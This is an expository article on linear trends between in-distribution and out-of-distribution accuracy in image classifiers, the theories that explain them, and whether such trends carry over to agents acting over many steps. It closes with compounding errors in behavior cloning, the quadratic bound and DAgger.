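# Linear generalization trends in classification and in sequential decision-making

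## Classifying fixed examples and acting over many steps

A linear generalization trend links machine-learning models' performance on familiar data to their performance on unfamiliar data. The best-known cases come from image classifiers, programs that give each picture one label from a list. A test is in-distribution (ID) if its pictures come from the same distribution as the training data. In practice, researchers create an ID test by setting aside part of one collection before training. A test is out-of-distribution (OOD) if its pictures come from a different distribution, for example because they were taken with other cameras, at another hospital or in a later year.

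Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) describe the basic experiment in *Accuracy on the Line*. They train many models on samples from one distribution, varying the models' design, amount of training data, random seed and other factors. They score every model on an ID test set and an OOD test set, then plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on one axis and OOD accuracy on the other. Their collection includes more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor methods to large neural networks.

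Both axes usually use a probit scale, which plots an accuracy *p* at Φ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. On this scale 50% is at 0, 84% at about 1 and 98% at about 2, while 0% and 100% are at minus and plus infinity. The stretching helps because a bounded quantity can follow a straight line only over a limited range.

On many plots of models' out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy against their in-distribution (ID) accuracy, the points fall close to one straight line. This linear trend is useful to forecasters. *Accuracy on the Curve* (Liang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) points out that anyone who knows the line's slope and intercept can estimate a model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy.

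Miller and colleagues motivate their work with a kitchen robot that should function in different homes, but their experiments score predictions on fixed images. Such a robot makes thousands of decisions in a row, and each one affects what it faces next. Whether a similar linear trend exists for systems like this is an open question, and stating it precisely requires some terminology.

### A delivery robot

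Suppose engineers build a robot to carry parcels inside buildings. The *state* of the robot and its surroundings at any moment includes where the robot is, which doors are open, and who is standing in the corridor. The robot rarely sees the whole state, so it works from an observation, such as a camera image. It picks an *action* (turn left, roll forward, call the lift), and a new state follows. Its *policy*, written π, is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it observes.

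An *episode* is one delivery attempt, from the loading bay until the parcel arrives or time runs out. The episode length, *T*, is the number of decisions in it. Each step can carry a reward, and the *return* is the total reward over the episode. If the engineers give a reward of 1 for a delivered parcel and no other reward, the average return is the success rate.

The remaining term is the *visited-state distribution*: how often each state occurs when a given policy is in charge. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define it as an average over the steps of an episode. If $d_\pi^t$ is the distribution of states at step *t* under policy π, then

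$$d_\pi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_\pi^t .$$

With $r_\pi(s)$ for the expected reward of the policy's action in state *s*, the expected return is

$$J(\pi) = T \cdot \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi}\left[\,r_\pi(s)\,\right].$$

(Ross and colleagues write the same identity with costs in place of rewards.) Compare the accuracy of a classifier *f* on a distribution *D* of pictures *x* with correct labels *y*:

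$$\mathrm{acc}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y) \sim D}\left[\,f(x) = y\,\right].$$

The classifier appears once in its formula, and *D* is the same for every model on the plot, whereas the policy appears twice because it affects both how well the agent acts in a state and which states it has to act in. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the state distribution at step 1 equals the initial distribution whatever the policy. After that, the distribution can differ from one policy to another.

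ID and OOD also apply to agents, except that engineers sample whole environments. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses "context" to mean the facts that stay fixed through an episode and distinguish one environment from another. For the delivery robot, a context might consist of a floor plan, a lighting level, a floor surface and a destination.

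Testing the robot in buildings it has never entered is therefore still an ID test if the engineers drew the training and test buildings at random from the same pool of offices. Testing it in a hospital would be OOD. Much published work on "generalization" in agents uses ID tests. For example, in the standard protocol for Procgen, a suite of computer-generated video games that Kirk and colleagues describe, an agent trains on 200 levels and is tested on the full range of levels those 200 came from.

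Kirk and colleagues also define a *generalization gap*, the return in training contexts minus the return in test contexts. They warn that a policy acting at random will probably have a gap of zero. The gap is measured for one policy at a time, while a trend describes many policies together. Even if every policy had a large gap, the points could still lie on a line, and a forecaster could use that line to predict test return from training return.

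### Where the shift comes from

When the robot leaves its training offices, what it observes may change while the right behavior stays the same. For example, evening light changes every camera image in a corridor but doesn't change the best route. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) gives a useful test for robots that handle objects, which is to ask whether an expert would act differently after the change. An expert would act the same way after a change in surface color, a blurred image or a rephrased instruction ("pick up carrot" instead of "pick up the carrot").

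When the dynamics or the task changes, the correct action changes too. A competent driver brakes earlier on a polished floor and takes a new route to a new address. Gao and colleagues list friction and an object's mass among the changes that may not show up in the image, so a policy may have no warning before the wheels slip. Real moves combine several kinds of change. A hospital has different lighting, floors and destinations, and a poor score there does not show which of them caused it.

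Kirk and colleagues catalogued 55 test environments, of which 42 varied the states in which episodes can start or unfold, 29 varied the observations, and 19 varied the dynamics. Only one varied the dynamics alone. They attribute this imbalance partly to convenience, since it is easier to change a simulator's colors than to make its physics adjustable.

A policy's own actions can also cause a shift, even if nothing in the building has changed. Suppose the robot learned by copying a human driver who always kept to the middle of the corridor. It steers slightly wrong, ends up close to a wall, and sees a view that rarely appears in the driver's recordings. Ross and colleagues observe that this breaks an assumption behind most statistical learning theory, that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

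A classifier faces only analogues of the other two shifts. Fog over a photograph changes its observations. If the dogs in its training pictures were mostly outdoors and the cats mostly indoors, a rule based on the background that worked in training can fail on pictures of indoor dogs, roughly as a braking habit can fail on a polished floor. But the classifier gets the same next test picture whether or not it labels the current one correctly.

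### Four features that could disturb a line

The states an agent visits depend on its policy, and this matters in practice. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) trained 160 agents to move simulated bodies, ten for each pairing of four bodies with four learning algorithms. They then started each agent from the middle of other agents' successful runs. On Humanoid, a two-legged body, agents trained with the PPO algorithm failed 3.9% of the time in ordinary tests, but 81.6% of the time when they took over from other PPO agents that differed only in random seed.

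The agents failed because each kept its balance by holding its upper body in its own posture and could not recover from another agent's. On Ant, a four-legged body that seldom falls over, PPO agents failed only 3.5% of the time after such a handover, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the task. Handovers are also artificial, and an agent left to itself may never enter the states in which it would fall. Still, the Humanoid result weakens the case for expecting a clean linear trend. Two agents with the same ID return may have faced almost entirely different situations, and a change of environment could cause problems in one agent's situations but not in the other's.

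An agent's errors can also compound, because its first mistake may take it to states where it has had too little training and is more likely to make further mistakes. A classifier with a 5% error rate gets about 5% of a long test wrong, regardless of image order.

Returns, like accuracies, are bounded. Chen and colleagues use rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, so the return over *T* steps lies between 0 and *T*, and dividing it by *T* lets it be plotted on a probit axis. But returns are often multimodal, meaning that runs fall into clumps with little in between. For example, a delivery robot may either deliver its parcel or get stuck behind a fire door.

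Lan and colleagues report figures of this kind for Humanoid agents trained with another algorithm, SAC. When these agents took over from one another, the runs in which they stayed upright had an average return of about 2,730 over the next stretch, and the runs in which they fell had about 320. Part of that gap arises because a fallen robot stops collecting reward. On Hopper, a one-legged body, the two groups were much closer (about 1,870 and 1,030). When the groups are far apart, the mean return is unlike that of any actual run. It mostly reflects the share of runs in each group, which a small change in a policy or a building may shift a lot.

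Finally, exploration shapes what an agent learns. Miller and colleagues drew all the training data for a given plot from one distribution, but two robots that learn by trial and error in the same offices gather different data, because each records only the places it went. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) argue in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this undermines the usual practice of holding back some data for testing, because such a test measures how well the agent uses the experience it collected, not how narrow that experience was.

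Their example is Amidar, a video game in which the player earns reward by tracing line segments on a grid. When they filled in one segment before play began, the agent's reward dropped by an order of magnitude, even though it started at least as close to finishing the level as usual. Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, likewise treats exploration as the main factor in how well an agent handles unseen states after a fixed amount of practice in one environment.

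This feature does not apply to all agents equally. Chen and colleagues distinguish online learners, which can gather data only through their own interactions, from offline learners, which receive a fixed record of another agent's behavior. A robot that copies recorded human driving resembles an offline learner. The driver's habits determine the gaps in its experience, so robots trained on the same recordings share the same gaps. Copying robots might therefore follow a linear trend more closely than self-taught ones, but this is a guess that has not been tested.

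### What "less regular" can mean

The question can now be put precisely. Take a stated group of agents, a stated ID set and OOD set of environments, and one measure of success. For agent *i* in the group, write

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{OOD}_i) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{ID}_i) + e_i .$$

Do the same *a* and *b* fit the whole group, with errors $e_i$ small enough to predict an agent's OOD score without testing it OOD?

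Given the four features above, a natural guess is that agents will be "less regular" than classifiers. This could mean at least four different outcomes, and the differences between them matter for forecasting.

The points may follow a curve instead of a line. Liang and colleagues trained 500 classifiers on each of several datasets in which 90% of the training examples belonged to a majority group and 10% to a minority, then tested them on an even mix. The points formed a precise curve, which bent more sharply when the training data contained a misleading association like the indoor-cat one. A higher ID score can go with a lower OOD score because the two tests weight the groups differently. ID accuracy is 0.9 times majority accuracy plus 0.1 times minority accuracy, while OOD accuracy weights each group by 0.5. In an invented example, one model scores 90% on the majority and 60% on the minority,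 and another scores 95% and 45%. The second model has higher ID accuracy (90% versus 87%) but lower OOD accuracy (70% versus 75%).

A curve is still a good basis for forecasts within the range of measured models, but a poor one beyond it. A straight line fitted to weak agents could give badly wrong predictions for strong ones. The choice of axes also matters, since most trends that are straight on probit axes curve on ordinary ones.

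Or the points may scatter more widely around the line. Miller and colleagues found this with tissue slides from a hospital that was absent from the training data. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50%, which is chance on a two-way question, to 95%. With that much spread, a forecast of the group's average may still be useful, but a forecast for one model is nearly useless. With agents, some of the spread will be sampling noise. If a robot's true success rate on deliveries is 80%, the rate measured over 20 trials will typically be off by about nine percentage points. It is therefore worth checking how many episodes were used for each point before attributing the scatter to compounding errors.

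Different families of agents may follow different lines. In wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, Miller and colleagues found one line for models pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of pictures, and another for models trained from scratch. Pooling the two groups would have made the results look like scatter around a single line. A forecaster can predict an agent's OOD performance well by identifying its family and scoring a few other agents from that family on the OOD test. This is difficult for a new training method, because no other agents have been trained with it yet.

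There may also be no relation, in which case the ID score doesn't help predict the OOD score and agents have to be tested under the new conditions. Two other situations look similar on a plot. If every agent scores near 100% on the ID test, the scores vary too little for any relation to show, and a harder ID test might reveal one. If every agent fails the OOD test, the ID score again doesn't help tell agents apart, but the next agent of that kind will probably fail too.

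## Theory and data on why classifier accuracies line up

Miller and colleagues found the closest linear fits between models' accuracies on a test set and on a remake of it. CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 thumbnail photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. CIFAR-10.2 is a later test set built by following the original procedure. Across 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a straight line on probit axes accounts for 99.7% of the variance in CIFAR-10.2 scores (R² = 0.997). For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, a similar remake, R² is 0.996.

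Lines fit almost as well under some larger shifts. R² is 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years, scored on each model's worst world region, and 0.990 for CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog. The fit is much looser for the wildlife photographs, where pretrained models follow their own line. There, R² is 0.881 for the pretrained models and 0.536 for those trained from scratch. People call all of these linear trends, but the CIFAR-10 line is far more useful for forecasting than the line for wildlife models trained from scratch.

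Miller and colleagues also varied the size of the models and the settings of the training algorithm, tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained on random subsets as small as 1% of CIFAR-10. In each case the points moved along the existing line rather than off it, with an R² of 0.99. A large network stopped early and a small one trained to the end will therefore have about the same OOD accuracy if their ID accuracies match.

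Older theory gives no reason to expect classifier accuracies to line up. It typically bounds the difference between a model's ID and OOD accuracy using a measure of distance between the two distributions. If the bound is ten points, a model with 85% ID accuracy could score from 75% to 95% on the OOD test. Such a bound makes OOD accuracy predictable only when the two accuracies are nearly equal, but real models' OOD accuracy is predictable even though it is several points below their ID accuracy.

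Models trained on data from a different source can fall off the main line. Miller and colleagues had ImageNet models classify CIFAR-10 images without any training on CIFAR-10. These models formed a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on the two tests. After further training on CIFAR-10, ImageNet models fell on the main line. Part of the usual drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from fitting the ID training set, which all the models on the main line had done.

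ID and OOD accuracy also rise together on *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on images with gradually increasing disturbances. Larger models were more robust on this benchmark, but in the DeiT3 family of networks, this advantage disappeared once ID accuracy was accounted for.

### Easy and hard pictures

An early explanation came from the first attempt to remake CIFAR-10, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018). The team collected about 2,000 new pictures and matched them to the old ones keyword by keyword. All 30 classifiers they tested did worse on the new pictures. Widely used networks fell from about 93% to 85%, and the best one fell from 97% to 93%. When new accuracy was plotted against old accuracy on linear axes, the points lay close to a line with a slope of 1.62, so a one-point lead on the old test became about 1.6 points on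 the new one.

To show how such a line could arise, Recht and colleagues imagine a test made of easy and hard pictures. A model has accuracy *a* on the easy ones, and its error rate on the hard ones is κ times as high. If a share *p* of the original test is hard, and a share *q* of the new test, then

$$1-\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{orig}} = (1-p+\kappa p)(1-a), \qquad 1-\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{new}} = (1-q+\kappa q)(1-a).$$

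Dividing one equation by the other removes *a*, the only quantity that differs between models:

$$1-\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{new}} = \frac{1-q+\kappa q}{1-p+\kappa p}\,\left(1-\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{orig}}\right).$$

This is a straight line. In the invented case below, κ is 6, and the share of hard pictures rises from 20% to 40%.

| Model | Easy pictures | Hard pictures | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
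| A | 90% | 40% | 80% | 70% |
| B | 95% | 70% | 90% | 85% |
| C | 98% | 88% | 96% | 94% |

From A to B, the original score rises by 10 points and the new score by 15. From B to C, they rise by 6 and 9 points. The slope is 1.5 both times, even though the models haven't changed and there are no new kinds of pictures.

The formula also implies that the new test multiplies every model's error rate by the same factor, which the data contradict. Recht and colleagues found a factor of about 1.7 for AlexNet, an old and weak network, and about 3 for some of the strongest networks. They offer the mixture only as an illustration, and a looser version avoids this contradiction. In that version, the models fall on a line whenever accuracy on hard pictures is the same linear function of accuracy on easy ones for all of them. In the experiments of Liang and colleagues, minority accuracy was a nonlinear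 function of majority accuracy, so the points followed a curve.

Recht and colleagues also added half of the new pictures to the training set and retrained one network. Its accuracy on the other half was 85.1% in one trial and 85.4% in another, compared with 84.9% before. This small gain fits the idea that the new test is a different mix of familiar pictures, though a thousand pictures is a small addition to a training set of 50,000.

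### A Gaussian model

The mixture gives a line on ordinary axes and leaves open why probit axes usually work better. Miller and colleagues offer a model in which the probit scale comes out of the algebra. There are two equally common classes, *y* = 1 and *y* = −1. An example is a list of *d* numbers, **x**, which scatters around a center **μ** for one class and −**μ** for the other, with the same spread σ in every direction:

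$$\mathbf{x} \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\boldsymbol{\mu},\, \sigma^2 I).$$

The shift replaces the center and the spread with

$$\boldsymbol{\mu}' = \alpha\boldsymbol{\mu} + \beta\boldsymbol{\Delta}, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma.$$

Here α rescales the difference between the classes and γ rescales the noise. **Δ** is a direction chosen uniformly at random, and β sets how far the center moves in that direction.

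A linear classifier multiplies the *d* numbers by weights **θ**, adds up the results and picks a class by the sign of the total. In this model the total follows a normal distribution, so the classifier's accuracy is Φ of a signal-to-noise ratio. Applying Φ⁻¹ recovers the ratio:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}) = \frac{\boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}}{\sigma\lVert\boldsymbol{\theta}\rVert}.$$

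Putting in the shifted center and spread gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\boldsymbol{\Delta}}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\theta}\rVert}.$$

The term with α/γ is a straight line, and the term with **Δ** is the scatter around it. In many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, which keeps the scatter small. The theorem of Miller and colleagues puts a number on this. If **θ** is independent of **Δ**, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

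$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}})\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

If α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = 1, as in the paper's simulation, and σ = 1, the slope is 0.7. An ID accuracy of 97.7% is 2 on the probit scale, so the predicted OOD value is 1.4, or about 92% accuracy. With 100,000 dimensions, as in the simulation, the 95% bound on the scatter is about 0.004 probit units. With 100 dimensions it is 0.14, enough to move a predicted accuracy of 76% by about four points either way.

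A classifier trained only on ID data meets the independence condition as long as nobody chose the shift with that classifier in mind. An adversary who knows the models can pick a **Δ** that aligns with some models' weights and not others', so models with equal ID accuracy can have very different OOD accuracies. Pretraining can break independence in a helpful way, since the pretrained models may lie above the line if the extra data contain information about **Δ**.

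Real photographs aren't Gaussian, and most classifiers aren't linear. In the simulation, nearest-neighbor and random-feature classifiers followed the same line even though the theorem does not cover them. A test on real images gives stronger support. The derivation requires the shift to preserve the relative amount of noise in each direction, so the linear trend should fail if ID data vary more in some directions than in others and the shift adds equal noise in all of them. Miller and colleagues added such noise to CIFAR-10 and got an R² of only 0.44. When they used noise that varied across directions in the same way as the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose to 0.93. The model does not explain why the same kinds of corruption gave straighter trends on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and Miller and colleagues leave the question open.

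### Models that make the same mistakes

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, do not assume Gaussian data or linear classifiers. They start from image classifiers' tendency to get the same pictures wrong. If two models with accuracies of 70% and 80% made mistakes independently, they would be both right or both wrong on 62% of pictures. Earlier work had found that, for ImageNet models, this rate was about 25 percentage points higher than independence implies.

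Their proof depends on how often a weaker model correctly classifies a picture that a stronger model gets wrong. If two models with 70% and 80% accuracy were independent, this would happen on 14% of pictures. Among 66 ImageNet models, it happened on less than 9% of pictures for every pair, and on less than 5% for about three quarters of the pairs.

For example, if three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each gets right everything that a weaker one does, then all three succeed on 60% of the pictures, only the two better models succeed on another 10%, and only the best succeeds on a further 10%. The first 10% group is the middle model's lead over the weakest, and the second is the best model's lead over the middle one. A new test changes the sizes of these groups, but if both 10% groups grow or shrink by about the same factor, the leads stay in proportion and the three points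 stay on a line.

If the groups change very differently, the accuracies no longer fall on a line. Mania and Sra give an example in which one 10% group grows to 40% and the other vanishes. The three models' accuracies on the new test are then 50%, 90% and 90%, and the middle model is 20 points off the line through the other two.

Their proof therefore also needs a shift of limited size, and they measured the shift from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2. They grouped images by which of three models classified them correctly. Apart from an allowance of less than one percentage point, no group's share of the images shrank by more than 31% or grew by more than 38%. Under a shift of that size, three nested models with 60%, 70% and 80% accuracy can depart from a line by at most 5.5 points. Mania and Sra also construct an example with a shift within the same limits in which three models make independent mistakes,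 and the middle model misses the line by 16.3 points.

This account also weakens the argument that the Gaussian model is supported by the better linear fit on probit axes. A line fitted to the 66 ImageNet models has an R² of 0.988 on ordinary axes and 0.998 on probit axes, but two straight pieces on ordinary axes reach 0.997. The good probit fit is weak evidence about which theory is correct, because a gentle bend with almost any cause would look straight on a probit plot.

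Mania and Sra don't know whether the models resemble one another because of their training data, their design or something else. They guess that CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from many sources, does unusually well on ImageNet-V2 because it resembles earlier models less. If they are right, models built in a new way are the most likely to fall off the line, and these are also the models that forecasters most want to predict.

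### Scatter and reversal

Camelyon17 is the collection of tissue slides on which models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from 50% to 95% at a new hospital. The models decide whether small patches of the slides contain tumor. Most of the shift comes from differences in how hospitals stain and photograph tissue. The scatter remained when Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs for each model, so randomness in training does not explain it. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't strengthen the correlation. Heavy use of altered training images narrowed the spread considerably but did not eliminate it.

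One possible cause is repetition in the test set. Patches from the same slide or hospital look alike, so a test set with a huge number of patches may behave like a much smaller one. Miller and colleagues simulated this with CIFAR-10 by building sets from many altered copies of a few images. OOD accuracy became more variable, and repetition in the test set had a much larger effect than repetition in the training set. On slides, a model that misreads one hospital's stain could get thousands of patches wrong for that reason alone, while an otherwise equal model gets them right.

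A trend can also slope downward, so that models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found such inverse correlations on several real-world datasets, although their near absence from earlier comparisons had suggested that they were only a theoretical possibility. The choice of models seems to matter. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, note that other patterns appeared once researchers compared a more diverse set of models. A linear trend among similarly built models may partly reflect their similarity, as Mania and Sra's theory would suggest.

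Wrong labels can also reverse a trend. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies training sets with some wrong labels and many nuisance features, which are details irrelevant to the right answer. Modern networks can fit even the wrong labels perfectly. To label one photograph of a dog as a cat, for instance, a network has to rely on some detail peculiar to that photograph. Relying on such details may lower accuracy only slightly on an ID test, where they seldom matter, but lower it a lot after a shift that changes them. The paper shows that higher ID accuracy can go with lower OOD accuracy when there are enough wrong labels and nuisance features. Large datasets gathered automatically from the web tend to have wrong labels, so these conditions are not unusual.

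### Whether the benchmarks are too kind

Work from 2025 examines whether the many good linear fits reflect the tests more than the models. The concern is spurious correlations, which hold in the training data but fail elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube does well on an ID test but misses collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

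Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on spurious correlations, and show that the upward line disappears when these conditions hold. They audit the leading OOD datasets and find that most still show a line. They conclude that these datasets are unfit for measuring robustness to spurious correlations, and advise researchers to prefer the few datasets without a line.

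That advice makes sense for comparing training methods meant to resist misleading cues. A forecaster instead needs to know whether a coming deployment will resemble the datasets where accuracies fall on a line or those where they don't. A new camera or a later year may leave the useful cues intact, but a move from treated to untreated patients does not. Counting benchmarks can't show how often each kind of shift occurs in practice, because researchers chose the benchmarks for other reasons.

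OOD accuracy can rise with ID accuracy on a whole dataset but fall on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues recorded which OOD examples each of many models classified correctly, then searched for subsets on which OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. They used separate groups of models to find the subsets and to test them. In one case, 1,800 models were trained on four collections of chest X-rays to detect whether anything was wrong, and a fifth collection served as the OOD test set. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 on the whole OOD test set, but −0.60 on a subset containing more than 70% of the images. Models with higher overall accuracy were less accurate on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs.

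Two comparisons suggest that such a search would not find a reversed trend in every dataset. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the examples that most models got wrong showed hardly any correlation, so the method isn't simply collecting difficult pictures. The size of the reversed subset also varied widely, from only 6% to 8% of PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, to about half of a set of online comments that models had to classify as toxic or not. The conference version says the upward trend "can be" an artifact of pooling different examples, which fits this range better than the "often" in the preprint's abstract.

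The phrase "accuracy on the line" has come to include weaker correlations. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues apply it to any correlation above 0.3, which corresponds to an R² of 0.09. Even the correlation of 0.86 for chest X-rays gives an R² of only 0.74, compared with 0.997 between the two versions of CIFAR-10. A positive correlation is enough to guess which of two models will probably do better after a shift, but predicting how well a particular model will do requires a fit much closer to those first reported.

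The evidence is thinner for newer kinds of model. *OODBench* (2026) compared nine vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. The variance between models in the performance drop was about 4.6 times as large on merely difficult examples as on OOD examples. This hints that shifts still affect different models similarly, but nine models is a small sample. For language models, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) controls for the link between performance inside and outside the training domain before comparing OOD tests, because that link would otherwise dominate the comparison.

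### Looking for a line without labels

A forecaster often has examples from the new conditions but no correct answers for them. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek et al., 2022) offers a partial solution for neural networks. The method counts how often pairs of models give the same label, separately on ID and OOD examples, which doesn't require correct answers.

When the models' accuracies follow a line on probit axes, the rates at which pairs of models agree also follow a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. When the accuracies don't follow a line, the agreement rates generally don't either. So a forecaster can plot the agreement rates and, if they form a good line, use its slope and intercept to estimate OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. This is an empirical regularity, and models that share a misleading cue could agree and all be wrong.

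*ODP-Bench* (2025), a later comparison of methods for predicting OOD performance, supports part of that worry. It reports that current methods fail when a shift changes the mix of groups in the data and those groups carry strong spurious correlations. When each object class in PACS was tested separately, so that no strong spurious correlation remained, a method based on agreement ranked models well. Its rank correlation with their true performance was between 0.84 and 0.92 for six of the seven classes and 0.68 for the other.

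### Conditions behind the line

No existing theory predicts which real distribution shifts will produce a linear trend. Mania and Sra's conditions are sufficient, but they may not be necessary for the accuracies of practical models to line up. Still, the explanations rely on roughly the same four conditions, all of which may not hold when a model's outputs determine its next inputs.

1. Every model takes the same test. In the mixture of easy and hard pictures, the share of hard ones is a single number for all models, and Mania and Sra's groups of pictures have the same sizes whichever model is under examination.

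2. The score is an average over many separate examples, so an answer to one has no effect on the next. Camelyon17 suggests that the examples also have to be different enough from one another that a single quirk of a model can't decide a large part of its score.

3. Models tend to fail on the same examples. Recht and colleagues' hard pictures are hard for everyone, and in Mania and Sra's theory a stronger model seldom misses what a weaker one gets right. The Gaussian model manages without this condition, at the price of a very particular kind of data and shift.

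4. The shift does not depend on the model. The Gaussian theorem states this outright, as independence between the classifier and the direction of the shift. The other two accounts build it in by fixing the new distribution before they compare any models on it.

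## Theory of how one-step errors become episode losses

Theorists have mainly used *behavior cloning* to study what happens when a model's outputs determine its next inputs. Behavior cloning trains a policy by supervised learning to copy an expert's recorded actions. For example, engineers could record a human driver steering the delivery robot around its offices for a week, hold back some of the recordings, and train a policy on the rest to choose the driver's action in each state. They can then score the policy as they would a classifier. Its *one-step error*, ε, is the share of held-back states in which its action differs from the driver's.

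In the earlier notation, ε is an average over $d_{\pi^*}$, the distribution of states the expert π\* visits, while the return depends on $d_\pi$, the distribution of states the learned policy π visits. If the expert driver never grazed a wall, ε does not measure how the policy acts beside one.

This is why errors can compound. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) credits Pomerleau with first observing the problem in 1989 and notes that it keeps recurring in self-driving research.

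### The quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the loss from such mistakes can grow with the square of the episode length. Suppose, for example, that the policy errs with probability ε at each step while it is still on the driver's route. After its first mistake it never returns to the route, so it incurs a loss of 1 at that step and every remaining one.

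A first mistake at step *t* costs *T* − *t* + 1, and the policy gets to step *t* without a mistake with probability (1 − ε)^(*t*−1). The expected loss is therefore

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;=\; T - \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\right].$$

If mistakes are rare, (1 − ε)^(*t*−1) stays close to 1, and the sum is roughly ε(*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1), or about ε*T*²/2. For ε = 0.01 and *T* = 100, this approximation gives 50, while the exact sum is about 37. The approximation is too high because it also adds losses for mistakes the policy makes after its first, when it is already off course. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected loss would be ε*T* = 1.

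| Episode length (ε = 0.01) | Each mistake costs one step | Approximation ε*T*²/2 | Lost after the first mistake (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 1 | 50 | 37.2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5,000 | 901 |

The square law holds only while most episodes contain no mistake. At 1,000 steps, the approximation is five times the largest possible loss, and the exact loss is growing roughly linearly with *T*.

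The general theorem makes no assumption about when mistakes happen. Let *C*(π) be the expected total cost of an episode, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. As Ross and colleagues restate the result, a policy with one-step error ε on the expert's states satisfies

$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon .$$

This is twice the approximation above because the mistakes may come early. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* gives the informal argument. If the error probability at step *t* is ε*ₜ* and the policy cannot recover from a mistake, the loss is at most *T*ε₁ + (*T* − 1)ε₂ + … + ε*_T*. This sum never exceeds *T*²ε, and the loss cannot exceed *T* because each step adds at most 1.

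Expected loss depends heavily on when mistakes happen. For example, three hypothetical policies whose one-step error averages 0.5% over 100 steps would all get the same score on the recordings. The first is wrong half the time at the first step and never afterward, so its expected loss is 50. The second spreads its errors evenly and loses about 21.5. The third is wrong half the time at the final step only and loses 0.5.

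Ross and Bagnell's bound is tight: on some problems the extra loss does grow quadratically. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before, and at test time sees only its own previous prediction. For ε = 0.01 and *T* = 100, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 29 mistakes. On long sequences the share of steps with mistakes levels off at half, so the eventual loss varies even among problems with quadratic growth.

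### DAgger and recoverability

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is to collect the expert's advice in the states that the learner itself reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy takes control, and the expert gives the correct action for every state it visits.
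3. The engineers add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a policy trained only on a human's laps kept falling off the track, no matter how many laps it was trained on. The human's laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, and after 15 rounds of training its policy never fell off.

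In Super Mario Bros., the copying policy often got stuck against obstacles. Its expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings never showed the character pressed against one. DAgger's later policies could get free because earlier ones had got stuck against obstacles and the expert had supplied the right action.

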